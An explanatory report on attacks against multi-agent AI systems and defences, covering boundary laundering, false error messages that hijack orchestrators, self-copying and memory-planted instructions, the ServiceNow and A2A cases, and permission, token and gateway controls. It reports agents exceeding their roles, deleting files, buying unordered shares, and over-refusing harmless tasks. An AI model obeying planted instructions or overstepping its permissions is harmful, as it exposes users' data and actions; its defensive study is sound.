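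Besides being paraphrased, the text moves to a position of more authority. Peters-Gill and colleagues traced this in a system with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent that could send emails and Slack messages. All three ran GPT-5.2 with CaMeL, a defence in which one model plans the agent's actions from trusted instructions alone, without access to what the tools return. The user wanted a summary of some job applications sent to a colleague on Slack. The database contained an instruction to send the data to an outside address as well.

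The attack left the database agent's plan and the orchestrator's plan unchanged. But the orchestrator put the summary in its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as its user's instruction. That agent's planning model therefore handled the planted text as trusted and planned an email to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering", and it made the system insecure even though each agent was secure by itself.

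They also prove that the weakness exists in any hierarchy of two or more agents where one tool returns untrusted data and a user can ask an agent to use one tool's result in a call to another tool or agent. In every such hierarchy, some request lets the untrusted data shape another agent's plan. The proof does not show how often attackers would succeed. In a test with 949 attacks on each of five models, protecting the agents individually cut the average success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, and every attack that still worked used boundary laundering.

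Models may also check instructions less carefully when they come from other agents. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tried to get 18 models to install malware by giving them the same instruction in three ways. Seventeen models complied when the instruction came from the user, 15 when it was hidden in a document, and all 18 when another agent passed it on. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the three that resisted the instruction in the document but followed it when it came from another agent.

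The 100% figure makes this result look stronger than it is. Lupinacci and colleagues made up to 18 attempts per model and attack, and counted the model as vulnerable after a single success. They also built the receiving agent solely to carry out what the first agent sent, whereas a spreadsheet agent with a narrow brief has more reason to refuse. The test does show that a model that refuses an instruction in a document may still follow the same instruction when another agent sends it.

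### Hijacking the orchestrator

Orchestrators are vulnerable because they rely on subagents to report what went wrong and then look for another way to finish the job. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) describes attacks that exploit this with false error messages. In the simplest version, the user asks the team to read a file. The file contains what looks like a security error, with advice to run the file as a program to read it. The file agent reports the error, and the orchestrator tells the agent that can run code to run the file, which gives the attacker control of the computer.

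Security specialists call a component like the file agent a confused deputy, because an outsider tricks it into using its legitimate authority on the outsider's behalf. The file agent only reported what it read, but its report makes the attacker's request look like a trustworthy message from another agent.

The researchers tested three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, using models from 2024. AutoGen offered three ways of choosing the next agent. Magentic-One keeps a written record of the task, Selector works similarly without the record, and Round-Robin calls the agents in a fixed order. CrewAI used its default orchestrator, and MetaGPT used its Data Interpreter. In the main experiment, a web page led the agents to download the harmful file. The researchers used two wordings of the user's request and three false errors, and ran each combination 10 times.

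| Orchestrator | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% | 58% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% | 64% |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% | 58% |
| CrewAI | 62% | 43% | not tested | not tested | 53% |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% | 45% |

The averages are approximate. For AutoGen, the simple mean across the four models would be between 67% and 77%, higher than the paper reports.

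The same systems resisted more direct attacks, but this did little to protect them from the false error. Standard prompt injections from earlier research worked in 0% to 1% of runs. When openly asked to run the harmful program, teams using GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never ran it. When given the false error, they ran it in 58% to 90% of cases, depending on the orchestrator.

One agent's refusal or warning also sometimes failed to stop the others. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to produce harmful code, but the file agent then wrote some as an example and labelled it dangerous, and a third agent ran it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the danger and put warnings in the code, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then told the coding agent to run the program. A warning in the research notes would not help either if the orchestrator read only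 a status line.

The attack's success rates on AutoGen fell to about 20% when the false error and the program were on the same page, and were around 30% when the page was only an image. Stealing data was harder than taking over the computer, probably because it took more steps. On CrewAI, a malicious page caused the agents to send out personal data in 3% to 27% of runs.

Peters-Gill and colleagues ran the closest test on newer models, dividing AgentDojo's tools among an orchestrator and two to four subagents. Without CaMeL, planted instructions succeeded in 36.1% of attempts with GPT-4.1 and 24.6% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% with Claude Fable 5 and none with GPT-5.5. Fable 5 also refused more than half of the harmless tasks, so its low rate may partly reflect general caution. The test used a fixed set of attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues cite large tests in which attackers who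 adapted their methods had some success against every leading model. The benchmark also does not show how these models would handle a false error that appears to come from another agent.

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) separately measured parts of this path in a team of six agents that analyses companies' financial filings, a task similar to the takeover job. A poisoned document made the retrieval agent exceed its role in 48% of attempts, and a compromised agent's output made its recipient exceed its role in 36%. If these are consecutive, independent steps of one attack, both succeed in 0.48 × 0.36, or about 17% of attempts. Each further handoff the attacker needs lowers the chance. The figures are probably too high for a current system, because Paul and Nandy used models from 2024 and reported the result for the most vulnerable of three models in each case.

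### What the sandbox stops

A sandbox would limit the damage from the program in Triedman and colleagues' attack. The document agent's sandbox has no network access, so the program could not contact the attacker from there. It could do so from the research agent's sandbox, but it would find only the brief and the notes. Triedman and colleagues warn that isolation does not protect data in the same environment as the program, or the work that comes out of that environment. The spreadsheet agent's sandbox holds the whole data room, and a harmful program there could alter the forecast without internet access.

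The theft of the customer list involves no harmful program. The research agent fetches a page and writes notes, the spreadsheet agent reads a file it has permission to read, and the agents exchange messages. The sandboxes allow all of these actions because the job requires them, and don't check what the messages mean.

In one of the demonstrations in *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*, by the security company Trail of Bits, a web agent reads a planted instruction, later opens a page of medical records, and then comes across a page with an incomplete program. The agent fills in the program with the medical data and hands it to a second agent, which can run code. The second agent runs the program, which sends the data out.

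The demonstrations have no success rates, so they show that these routes exist but not how often the attacks succeed. For the basic attack, Trail of Bits suggests labelling each input with its source, keeping that label attached as the input moves through the system, and having ordinary software block steps that should not follow from that source. A request that began on a web page could then never trigger a search of the data room, even if the orchestrator approved it.

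### Delayed and self-copying instructions

A planted instruction can take effect in a later task. In another Trail of Bits demonstration, a web agent saves a planted instruction as one of the user's preferences. When the user later asks about an unrelated page, the agent follows the saved preference and passes code from that page to another agent, which runs it. A research agent that followed one industry for weeks could save such a preference during one deal and act on it in the next. Trail of Bits recommends letting agents save only values from a fixed list, such as "Fahrenheit" or "Celsius" for a weather service.

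An attacker can also send instructions by a route that nobody checks. Trail of Bits gave one web agent a tool that inspected incoming web content for attacks, then hid the instruction in the web address, which the tool did not inspect. The Tarnbrook record has a field for the article's address, and every agent that handles the record would read it. The program that fills in this field could remove any part of the address not needed to find the page.

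Loops between agents give an attacker more chances. In an example from Trail of Bits, a code agent can publish web pages and a web agent reads them. A planted program makes the code agent publish a new page, and the web agent picks up a lasting instruction from it. In the takeover team, the document agent and the spreadsheet agent form a loop by querying each other, although neither can publish on the web.

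In 2024, Lee and Tiwari described self-copying instructions, which they called "prompt infection". The planted text also makes each agent repeat it in its own output. According to Triedman and colleagues, teams of agents running GPT-4o went on to take harmful actions, such as stealing data, more than 80% of the time. The survey of agent security describes a more extreme experiment, in which a single manipulated image passed from agent to agent and overcame the safety training of more than a million of them.

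Copying the instruction word for word helps the attacker because a paraphrase might lose it. The takeover job has only a few handoffs, so the instruction has little room to spread within the team. But the memo leaves the team at the end, and if the firm sends it to a bank, an agent there may read it too.

Two agents can also follow the same planted instruction after reading the same page. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a run with a MiniMax M3 orchestrator and subagents running MiniMax M2.5. A page about good programming practice contained an instruction to delete a file. The first subagent deleted it. A second, assigned to verify the first one's work, opened the page, confirmed its contents and carried out the same deletion. The orchestrator accepted both reports, and the final answer did not mention the missing file. This is one run with one family of models, but it shows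 a risk of giving reviewers the original sources. The reviewer who compares Tarnbrook's revenue with the article also reads whatever else is on the page, which is another reason not to give that reviewer access to the data room.

A planted instruction can also spread from a parent agent to the subagents it creates. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) demonstrated this on OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework, and confirmed it with models from five more companies. A new subagent can inherit all, some or none of its parent's memory. If it inherits everything, it receives any planted instruction along with the useful background. It may also keep working from the old copy after the parent's memory has changed. An orchestrator that has read poisoned notes should therefore start its checking agent with a fresh brief and the analyst's original request.

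### Private workspaces and a common gateway

The benchmark *WeClawArena* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the arrangement of separate computers that exchange messages. It gives each simulated user an agent with a private workspace in a Docker container, which holds that user's files, database, tools and rules. All messages between agents pass through a gateway that records them, along with every tool call and file change.

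The benchmark has 124 tasks in bargaining, bidding, travel, software development, clinical work and trading. Each has one harmless version and four attacked versions, for 620 scenarios in total. In the attacked versions, the attacker tries to derail the cooperation, corrupt evidence or tools, expose private data, or bypass a required approval. The attacker may add a message, a file or a database entry but cannot directly change the final result, so harm occurs only if the agents act on the planted material. A separate model reads the records and counts an attack as successful only if it finds both actual harm and a clear link to the attack.

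| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 29.1% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 32.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 39.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 40.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 55.6% |

The attacks succeeded 1,152 times. The paper gives an overall rate of 30.8%, but the run counts in its per-model table work out to about 35%. Getting around approvals worked most often, in 43% of cases, followed by corrupting evidence or tools (36%), exposing private data (27%) and disrupting the agents' cooperation (18%). A second model judged the same records and agreed substantially with the first, and both flagged fewer than 1% of the harmless runs as attacks.

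In 117 of the successful attacks, the agents also completed their task, so a user who looked only at the result would have noticed nothing. One buyer's agent, running Kimi K2 Thinking, took a settlement price from a planted source and completed the purchase at that price. Even Opus 4.7 failed on a hotel booking. It refused to use a forged approval number, then submitted the booking with the approval field empty, and the booking went through.

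Private workspaces did not prevent these attacks, because the harmful material travelled through channels the agents needed for their work. The gateway did not stop them either, but Wang and colleagues designed it only to record events, so the results are not evidence against gateways that block messages. WeClawArena's agents represent different people, sometimes with opposing interests, whereas the takeover agents all work for one analyst. Its rates therefore can't predict how often an attack on the takeover team would succeed.

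### Cases in products

Security researchers have made attacks of this kind work in commercial software, but the cases below are demonstrations without real victims.

The clearest example involves Now Assist, the AI agents in ServiceNow's business software. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni created a user who could open support tickets but not read other people's. Acting as this user, he wrote an instruction for the agents into a ticket. When an administrator asked a harmless agent to categorise the ticket, it called on a more powerful agent, which copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the user's ticket. The agents ran with the administrator's rights, not those of the user who wrote the instruction. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user administrator rights and to email data out.

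ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. The attack relied on default settings that put agents deployed in the same place on one team and let them find one another. The Hacker News (2025) reported the findings in November. ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended, and clarified its documentation. AppOmni, which sells a product for monitoring such agents, recommends giving separate tasks to separate teams and requiring a user's approval before an agent changes records or sends emails. If the harmless agent had been on its own team, it could still have read the instruction but would have had no powerful agent to call on.

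In the same month, *When AI Agents Go Rogue* (Underhill, 2025) reported a different attack on agents that communicate through A2A. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated it with a financial assistant that asks an outside research assistant for market news. The research assistant is malicious and sends the financial assistant a series of follow-up requests before delivering the news. In one demonstration, the financial assistant revealed its instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation. In another, it bought 10 shares that the user had not ordered. An ordinary chat window would probably have shown only the news summary.

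The protocol worked as designed, and the attacker used the feature that lets an agent ask for more information during a task. Unit 42 had not seen the technique in real attacks. It considers the risk lower when one administrator controls all the agents, so the investment firm would be more exposed if it bought its research agent from an outside supplier. In that case, the firm could follow Unit 42's main recommendation and require the analyst to confirm important actions in a separate window that no agent can write to.

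In 2026, researchers also demonstrated attacks on other released software, including OpenClaw (Cai and colleagues) and the coding agents in *Compaction Laundering*. In the ServiceNow case, the planted instruction worked because the agents used the rights of whoever had started the job. How much an attacker can gain therefore depends heavily on the authority each agent receives with its task.

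## How permissions are passed from the user to subagents

Suppose the analyst can open the data room, browse the web, email people outside the firm and read files from the firm's other deals. No subagent needs all of these rights, but in the simplest multi-agent systems every subagent gets them. The orchestrator receives the user's credential and passes it to each subagent, and the model alone decides which actions are appropriate.

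In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) built a small system of this kind and assumed that an attacker fully controlled the model's output. The system used a bearer credential, which works for anyone who has a copy. The attacker could misuse an agent's legitimate access, use a stolen credential from elsewhere, and take on permissions that the task did not need. Hijacking a single subagent inevitably gave access to everything the user could reach, because nothing outside the model checked the actions.

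Their review of existing software is more informative. They ran a scripted agent in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, and found that its tool calls went through even when unrelated to its task. They also read the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. None of the three frameworks confines a hijacked agent by default. Their makers don't present them as authorisation systems, so developers have to add those restrictions themselves.

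### What subagents inherit in two products

In Claude Code, a developer defines a subagent in a text file. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a subagent whose file lists no tools inherits nearly all the main conversation's tools, including its MCP connections. If the main agent can open a data room through such a connection, a research subagent with no tools listed can open it too, even if the developer meant it only to browse the web.

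The subagent also inherits the permission mode, which determines when Claude Code prompts the user before acting. The file can set a different mode, but Claude Code ignores it if the main conversation is in one of the modes with fewer prompts. An analyst who turns off prompts for the main agent therefore also turns them off for its subagents.

A developer can narrow these rights by listing the tools a subagent may use or those it may not. For finer control, the developer can write a hook, which is a script that Claude Code runs before each tool call. Anthropic gives the example of a script that blocks any database command containing words such as INSERT or DELETE, so the agent can only read the database. The script applies the same rule even if a prompt injection has changed what the agent tries to do. However, Claude Code ignores any setting whose name it doesn't recognise and reports no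 error, so a developer who writes `disallowedtools` instead of `disallowedTools` leaves the subagent with all the tools they meant to block.

According to OpenAI, a Codex subagent also inherits the session's MCP connections unless its own configuration file specifies others. By default, it cannot start further subagents, which at least keeps inherited permissions from spreading further down.

In both products, the developer has to take rights away from subagents. If the developer of the takeover team forgot to do this, the research agent would have both web access and the data-room connection, and its separate sandbox would protect very little.

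### The confused deputy

The false error messages in the previous section turned agents into confused deputies. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operators had given it permission to write to that directory.

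The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write its debugging output to that file. The user did not have permission to change the file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the records.

The compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the operators, and no way to specify which it was using for a given file. The operators first added a command that let a program choose between them. Some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and the rules became harder to follow. Hardy preferred capabilities, each of which both identifies a file and grants access to it. Instead of typing a file name, the user would have had to hand over a capability for the output file, and this user had none for the billing records.

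The spreadsheet agent is in the same position as the compiler because it can open the data room and takes requests from agents that can't. If each request had to carry its own capability, the research agent's request for the customer list would fail because the research agent has no such capability to attach. This requirement would not help if the orchestrator adopted the request as its own and attached its own capability, which is what an attacker would try to achieve through injection.

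Connections between agents and tools can have the same weakness. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns about proxy servers that connect many clients to another company's service under a single fixed identity. A malicious client can use the consent stored in a user's browser from an earlier login to gain access that the user never approved.

### Narrowing authority at each delegation

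Delegation is the passing of a task, with authority to act on it, from a user or agent to another agent. Attenuation is the rule that each delegation may narrow this authority and never widen it. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, turns the rule into a formula. An agent's scope S has four parts:

- R, the resources it may use
- A, the types of action it may take
- D, the classes of data it may handle
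- X, the combinations of actions that are forbidden

When one agent delegates to another, software combines the first agent's scope with the scope that the second agent's role allows:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

Intersection (∩) keeps only what both sides permit, so the first three parts can never grow, while union (∪) keeps everything that either side forbids, so no prohibition is lost.

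In the takeover job, the analyst's scope includes email and the files of other deals. The orchestrator's role needs neither, so they drop out at the first delegation. The spreadsheet agent's role is a standard profile that the firm uses for many jobs, and it includes some rights the orchestrator doesn't have:

| | The orchestrator has | The role allows | The spreadsheet agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
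| Resources | Data room, templates, job files, public websites | Data room, templates, job files, the firm's accounting system | Data room, templates, job files |
| Actions | Read, write, send messages, request web pages | Read, write, send messages, send email | Read, write, send messages |
| Data classes | Public, internal, confidential | Public, internal, confidential | Public, internal, confidential |
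| Forbidden combinations | Carrying data from the data room to the web | Reading the data room and sending email | Both |

The agent gets no access to the accounting system, because the orchestrator had none to pass on. It can't send email either, so the second prohibition has no effect in this job. The same calculation gives the other two agents these scopes:

| | Research agent | Document agent |
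|---|---|---|
| Resources | Public websites, its own job files | Memo template, job files |
| Actions | Read, write, send messages, request web pages | Read, write, send messages |
| Data classes | Public | Public, internal, confidential |
| Forbidden combinations | Carrying data from the data room to the web | Carrying data from the data room to the web |

How well the formula limits subagents' permissions depends on how well the firm has written the roles. If every role allowed everything, every subagent would receive the orchestrator's full scope.

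Muruaga enforces the scopes at a policy enforcement point, a gateway outside the model that sits between the agents and their tools. A hijacked model can request any action, but the request reaches the tool only if the gateway allows it. An instruction such as "always ask before deleting" gives no such protection, because the model can ignore it. The sandbox must also block direct connections, because an agent that can run its own programs could otherwise bypass the gateway and connect to a website.

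### Combinations that separate checks miss

The theft of the customer list respects every agent's scope, so a gateway that judges each action separately allows the whole sequence.

Muruaga's gateway therefore keeps one record of the types of action taken during a session, whichever agent took them. It refuses any action that would complete a forbidden combination. The simplest rule would forbid reading a confidential file and sending anything out in the same session. This rule would work well for a single agent that summarises contracts.

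It would not work for the takeover team. Requesting a web page counts as sending something out, because the address can carry data. Once the spreadsheet agent opened the data room, the gateway would block all further web research. The orchestrator could schedule the research first, but then no steps would overlap and the job would take 54 minutes instead of 39. Muruaga also lets whoever starts the session declare that a job needs both halves of a forbidden pair, which lifts the prohibition. The takeover job needs both, so lifting the prohibition would also permit the theft.

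A forbidden sequence of three actions fits the job better, and such a declaration cannot lift it. The sequence would be opening the data room, then sending the research agent a message, then requesting a web page:

| Action | Checked separately | Checked against the record |
|---|---|---|
| Research agent opens the attacker's article | Allowed | Allowed |
| Spreadsheet agent reads the customer list | Allowed | Allowed |
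| Spreadsheet agent sends the names to the research agent | Allowed | Allowed |
| Research agent looks up a customer on the attacker's site | Allowed | Refused |

The rule also works if the names pass through the document agent or the orchestrator, because the record lists the types of action regardless of who sent the message. But legitimate requests can follow the same pattern. When the spreadsheet agent rejects Tarnbrook's 2024 revenue and asks for the 2025 figure, the gateway would refuse the search. The orchestrator could get around this by sending the question in a new session, where the record is empty. An attacker could also get around the rule by splitting the theft across two sessions, and this was the only prohibited attack that succeeded in Muruaga's own tests.

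Muruaga proves that no series of permitted actions can produce a prohibited outcome if three conditions hold. The list must cover at least one necessary combination for every such outcome, it must stay the same throughout the session, and the gateway must check actions one at a time. Under these conditions, the gateway would refuse the action that completed a listed combination.

The last condition matters when agents work in parallel, because if the gateway checked two actions at the same moment, each check could miss the other action, and both would pass. Checking actions one at a time should add little delay. A full check took 0.24 milliseconds or less in 99% of cases, though Muruaga measured this on an otherwise idle laptop with one check running at a time.

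It is harder to guarantee that the list is complete. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 attacks on agents with tools, the full list stopped all 544 attempts to steal data. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list, 39.9% of those attempts succeeded.

### How far a hijacked agent can reach

A second theorem concerns the blast radius. Muruaga gives each resource a score from 0 to 1 according to how many people or systems it affects, how hard the damage would be to undo, and how sensitive the data is. Each agent has a ceiling on the total score of the resources it uses. It can reach a resource only if the resource is in its scope and adding the score would not push the total over the ceiling.

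The theorem states that an agent can never reach a resource that the agent delegating to it could not reach. It requires that scopes only narrow, ceilings never rise, and scores are the same for every agent. A subagent must also start with its parent's prior usage counted against its ceiling. Otherwise, an orchestrator near its ceiling could get a fresh allowance by starting a subagent.

In Muruaga's examples, a shared team document scores 0.40 and a customer's personal data scores 0.72. The suggested ceiling falls by 30% at each delegation. If the analyst starts with 1.0, the orchestrator gets 0.7 and the spreadsheet agent gets 0.49, which is enough to open the document but not the customer data. If the orchestrator had already used 0.2, the spreadsheet agent would have 0.29 left and could open neither.

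The theorem allows an agent's reach to stay the same at every delegation, so reach shrinks only if the firm's settings reduce it. The guarantee also covers only what a hijacked agent can do itself. If the research agent persuades the spreadsheet agent to open the data room, the spreadsheet agent is acting within its own scope, so only the session record or a check on the message could stop the theft.

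### What the different kinds of token do

Authority usually travels between programs as a token, a piece of data that a service accepts as proof of permission. Many tokens come from OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an application access to a service without revealing a password. The table compares the main methods, drawing partly on Dantuluri and Sundi's review of nine standards:

| Method | Problem it solves | Problem it leaves |
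|---|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange: an agent trades its token for a new one for the subagent | The new token can record that the subagent acts for the orchestrator, which acts for the analyst | The exchange doesn't have to reduce the rights |
| Short-lived tokens | A stolen token soon stops working | A thief can use it until then, and long jobs need renewals |
| Tokens bound to one holder, who proves possession of a secret key | A thief can't use a stolen token without the key | A hijacked agent is still the rightful holder |
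| Capability tokens, to which any holder can add restrictions | Nobody along the chain can remove a restriction | They do not by themselves stop harmful combinations of permitted actions |
| MCP authorisation | A token for one server does not work on another | Rights don't narrow from agent to agent, and no record shows the chain of delegation |

Dantuluri and Sundi found no standard that covered everything, so they combined several in a broker, a program between the agents and their tools. In the takeover job, the broker would first issue a token based on the analyst's login. When the orchestrator delegates the workbook to the spreadsheet agent, the broker would exchange this token for one that only that agent can use. The new token would permit only reading the data room and writing the workbook, and would expire after perhaps 20 minutes. The broker would check the token's signature, holder,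 expiry time and restrictions at every tool call. Each check took about 2.6 millionths of a second in their test.

The broker rejected all 200,000 forged tokens and resisted 11 attacks on its design, but a stolen token worked when the attacker could also present the victim agent's identity. Binding a token to an agent is therefore only as secure as the system that identifies the agent. Keeping the agent's identity key outside the sandbox, like other secrets, makes it harder to steal.

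The Model Context Protocol (MCP) matters most in practice because many agents use it to reach their tools. Its *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional, but a server that supports it must refuse tokens issued for any other server and must not pass them on. If the research agent connected to a malicious server, that server could not use the agent's token to log in elsewhere.

One part of the specification lets an agent's permissions grow during a task, which is the opposite of attenuation. If the agent lacks a permission, the server refuses the request and names the missing permission. The agent's software then applies for a new token that covers both the permissions it requested earlier and the new one. For example, a spreadsheet agent that starts with permission to read files and later needs to save one ends up with a token that allows both. The Agentic AI Foundation explains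 that long tasks can need more privileges as new information comes in. Keeping the earlier permissions prevents interruptions, but the token tends to become more powerful the longer the job lasts. A developer could instead give the agent a separate token for the step that needs the new permission and let it expire.

MCP servers often fall short of the specification. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study of 7,973 public servers in which more than 40% offered tools without authentication. The study also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each.

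### How well the controls have worked

Muruaga tested the gateway on AgentDojo, the set of office tasks with planted instructions. The test software inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so the results didn't depend on whether the model followed the planted instructions. Without the gateway, attempts to send data or money out succeeded in 75% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of task and attack. With the gateway, none succeeded. The success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for attacks that delete things, and from 90.5% to 12.1% for attacks that change or create entries.

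The gateway also blocked some legitimate work. In a separate test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of user tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated user gave the approvals. Banking tasks had the largest drop under the strict setting, from 68.8% to 50.0%. Completion of travel tasks did not fall when the simulated user could approve actions.

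Muruaga wrote the forbidden combinations for these benchmarks knowing their tasks and tools, and also designed the attacks meant to get around those rules. An outside attacker facing a firm's own list might succeed more often. The benchmarks did not test delegation, so Muruaga tested it separately with 99 scripted chains of two to eight delegations, all of which gave the expected result. Progent, an older policy system, also stopped every attack in a direct comparison and completed about as many tasks, so the low rates of successful attacks are not unique to this design.

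Dantuluri and Sundi measured how much a hijacked subagent could reach in a simulated environment with 8,100 possible actions. It could take all 8,100 with the user's full credential, but only 1.5 on average with the broker, over 2,000 random scenarios. The average is that low because the broker allows exactly the actions that a task includes, and the simulated tasks were small. A real spreadsheet agent needs far more than two actions. The more useful finding is that, with the broker, the subagent's reach depends on its task and doesn't grow when the firm connects more systems.

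That test used no language model, and the researchers have not yet built the broker into any of the frameworks they criticise. They work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they have not released their code. They report that the broker blocks confused-deputy attacks, but it can block only those that require permissions the agent doesn't have.

*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the agent that reviews requests is compromised. One agent gathers information, a second (the Validator) approves or rejects the proposed action, and a third carries it out. Before any action, a program checks that the approval has a valid signature and that a written policy permits the action. The researchers ran 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, three times each.

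In the first attack, a hostile program with the secret key for signing approvals replaced the Validator and approved everything. Every unsafe action went ahead without the checks and none did with them, although the Validator remained compromised throughout.

Much of this result follows from how the experiment was set up. The Validator failed in every case because the researchers had replaced it. The policy blocked every unsafe action because they had derived it from the same labels that they used to score the test. They then wrote a second policy without using the labels, and it also blocked every unsafe action, but they had written the tasks too. The experiment does show that the policy, not the signature check, stopped the unsafe actions. In a single run of the 60 tasks with the signature check alone, the attacker did as well as with no checks, because the stolen key produced valid signatures.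 The policy alone blocked every unsafe action. A signature can show who approved an action, but the system still needs a separate rule to decide whether that action is permitted.

The second attack placed a forged approval in a document that the first agent retrieved. No unsafe action went ahead, even without the checks, because the Validator treated the forgery as suspicious. However, it became so suspicious that it also blocked 49.1% of the legitimate tasks. Safin and colleagues then had another agent remove claims of prior approval before the Validator saw them, which reduced the figure to 7.4%. The forgery was easy to recognise, so a subtler one might not be removed as reliably. An attacker who can't steal anything from an investment firm may still be able to stop its work by triggering these blocks.

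### Approval, revocation and records

Some actions are serious enough that a person should decide whether to allow them. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes approval for a single action, approval for all actions of that type during the session, and a mode that approves certain requests automatically. Approval for the whole session is convenient but risky with several agents. If the analyst allows web requests for the session because the research agent needs one page, the approval may also cover a request that an attacker plants later.

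The analyst also needs to know which agent is asking. The command-line version of OpenAI's Codex shows the name of the agent's thread with each request and lets the user open the thread before deciding. If nobody is available to answer, the action fails and the parent agent receives an error. A developer should tell the orchestrator to stop at that point, since orchestrators tend to look for another way to finish the job.

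Muruaga ties each approval to one exact action, including the file and the recipient, and lets the agent use it only once. If the analyst approves sending the memo to a bank, the agent can't use that approval to send the workbook, or to send the memo to someone else. A formula decides when to ask:

I = w₁ × irreversibility + w₂ × blast radius + w₃ × sensitivity

Each factor ranges from 0 to 1, and the gateway requests approval when I exceeds a threshold. With equal weights and a threshold of 0.6, emailing the memo might score 1.0, 0.7 and 1.0 on the three factors, giving I = 0.9, so the gateway would request approval. Saving a new version of the workbook might score 0.1, 0.1 and 1.0, giving I = 0.4, so it wouldn't. Requesting approval only for serious actions also helps counter the habit of agreeing to everything, which weakened the approvals in Claude Code.

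The gateway refuses an action if its approval is missing or unclear. This rule would have blocked the hotel booking in WeClawArena, which went through with an empty approval field. But approval can't help if a harmful request looks reasonable. During a takeover, a request for the spreadsheet agent to read the customer list would look normal, and the analyst would probably approve it unless it also showed that the idea came from a web page.

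If the firm discovers a hijacked agent, it has to withdraw the agent's authority quickly. In Dantuluri and Sundi's broker, revoking a token also disables every token derived from it. The firm can therefore stop all three subagents by revoking the orchestrator's token, or stop only the research agent by revoking that agent's token. Revocation doesn't affect what an agent has already passed on. If the research agent was hijacked at minute 10 and the firm noticed at minute 30, the document agent would already have the notes. The firm would have to find every file based on them, which it could do only with good records.

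A useful log includes the whole chain of delegation, for example "the spreadsheet agent, acting for the orchestrator, acting for the analyst, opened the customer list at 10:42". In the attack on ServiceNow, a log with only the administrator's name would have made it look as if the administrator had copied the confidential ticket.

An attacker may also try to alter the log. In Muruaga's system, each entry contains a hash of the one before it, so changing or removing an entry in the middle breaks the chain. Deleting the most recent entries doesn't break it, because no later entry contains their hashes. The firm should therefore store the latest hash elsewhere at regular intervals. The gateway refuses all actions when the log is unavailable, so an attacker can't disable the log and then act unseen.

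### Misuse of permitted actions

An agent can do harm with exactly the rights its task requires. On InjecAgent, 60.4% of the attacks aimed at direct harm rather than theft still succeeded with Muruaga's full set of rules in place. Most of these needed only one action, which the agent was allowed to take. On AgentDojo, 18 attacks succeeded. Twelve of them created a calendar event, and the gateway could not distinguish these events from those the user's task involved.

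In the takeover job, the equivalent is the seller planting a false growth rate in a market article. The research agent reports it, and the spreadsheet agent enters it in the forecast. Every token is valid, every action is within scope, and the log correctly records who wrote to the workbook. To stop this, a check would have to take into account where the growth rate came from.

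## Restricting which data and calls may pass between agents

Some defences take account of where information such as the seller's false growth rate came from, and others fix the permitted steps before any agent has read a web page. There are three main kinds:

| Defence | Input | Rule | Output | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reader and planner | The user's request; outside text in closed variables | The model with tools never reads the text | A plan, and restricted values such as a date or "yes" | The text can still supply a wrong value |
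| Labels on data | Data marked with its origin and permitted readers | A result inherits the labels of everything behind it | Each call allowed or refused | Nearly everything ends up untrusted |
| Map of permitted calls | The user's request and a list of the agents | Each call must follow a route on the map | Each call allowed or refused | Harmful content can take a permitted route, and useful detours fail |

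### One model reads and another acts

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing an assistant into two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never reads text from outside. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, mediates between them.

If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model instructs the controller to fetch the email, store it as `$VAR1` and have it summarised. The controller sends the email to the quarantined model, stores the summary as `$VAR2`, and notifies the privileged model only that the summary is ready. The privileged model then instructs the controller to show the user `$VAR2`, without ever receiving the summary itself. An instruction in the email to delete the whole mailbox can spoil the summary, but it never reaches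 a model that can delete anything.

Willison lets the privileged model see the quarantined model's output only if a program can check it against a fixed list, such as a choice between three categories. Any other output stays dangerous, even after further models have rewritten it. By this standard, the document agent should trust the research notes no more than the web pages they draw on.

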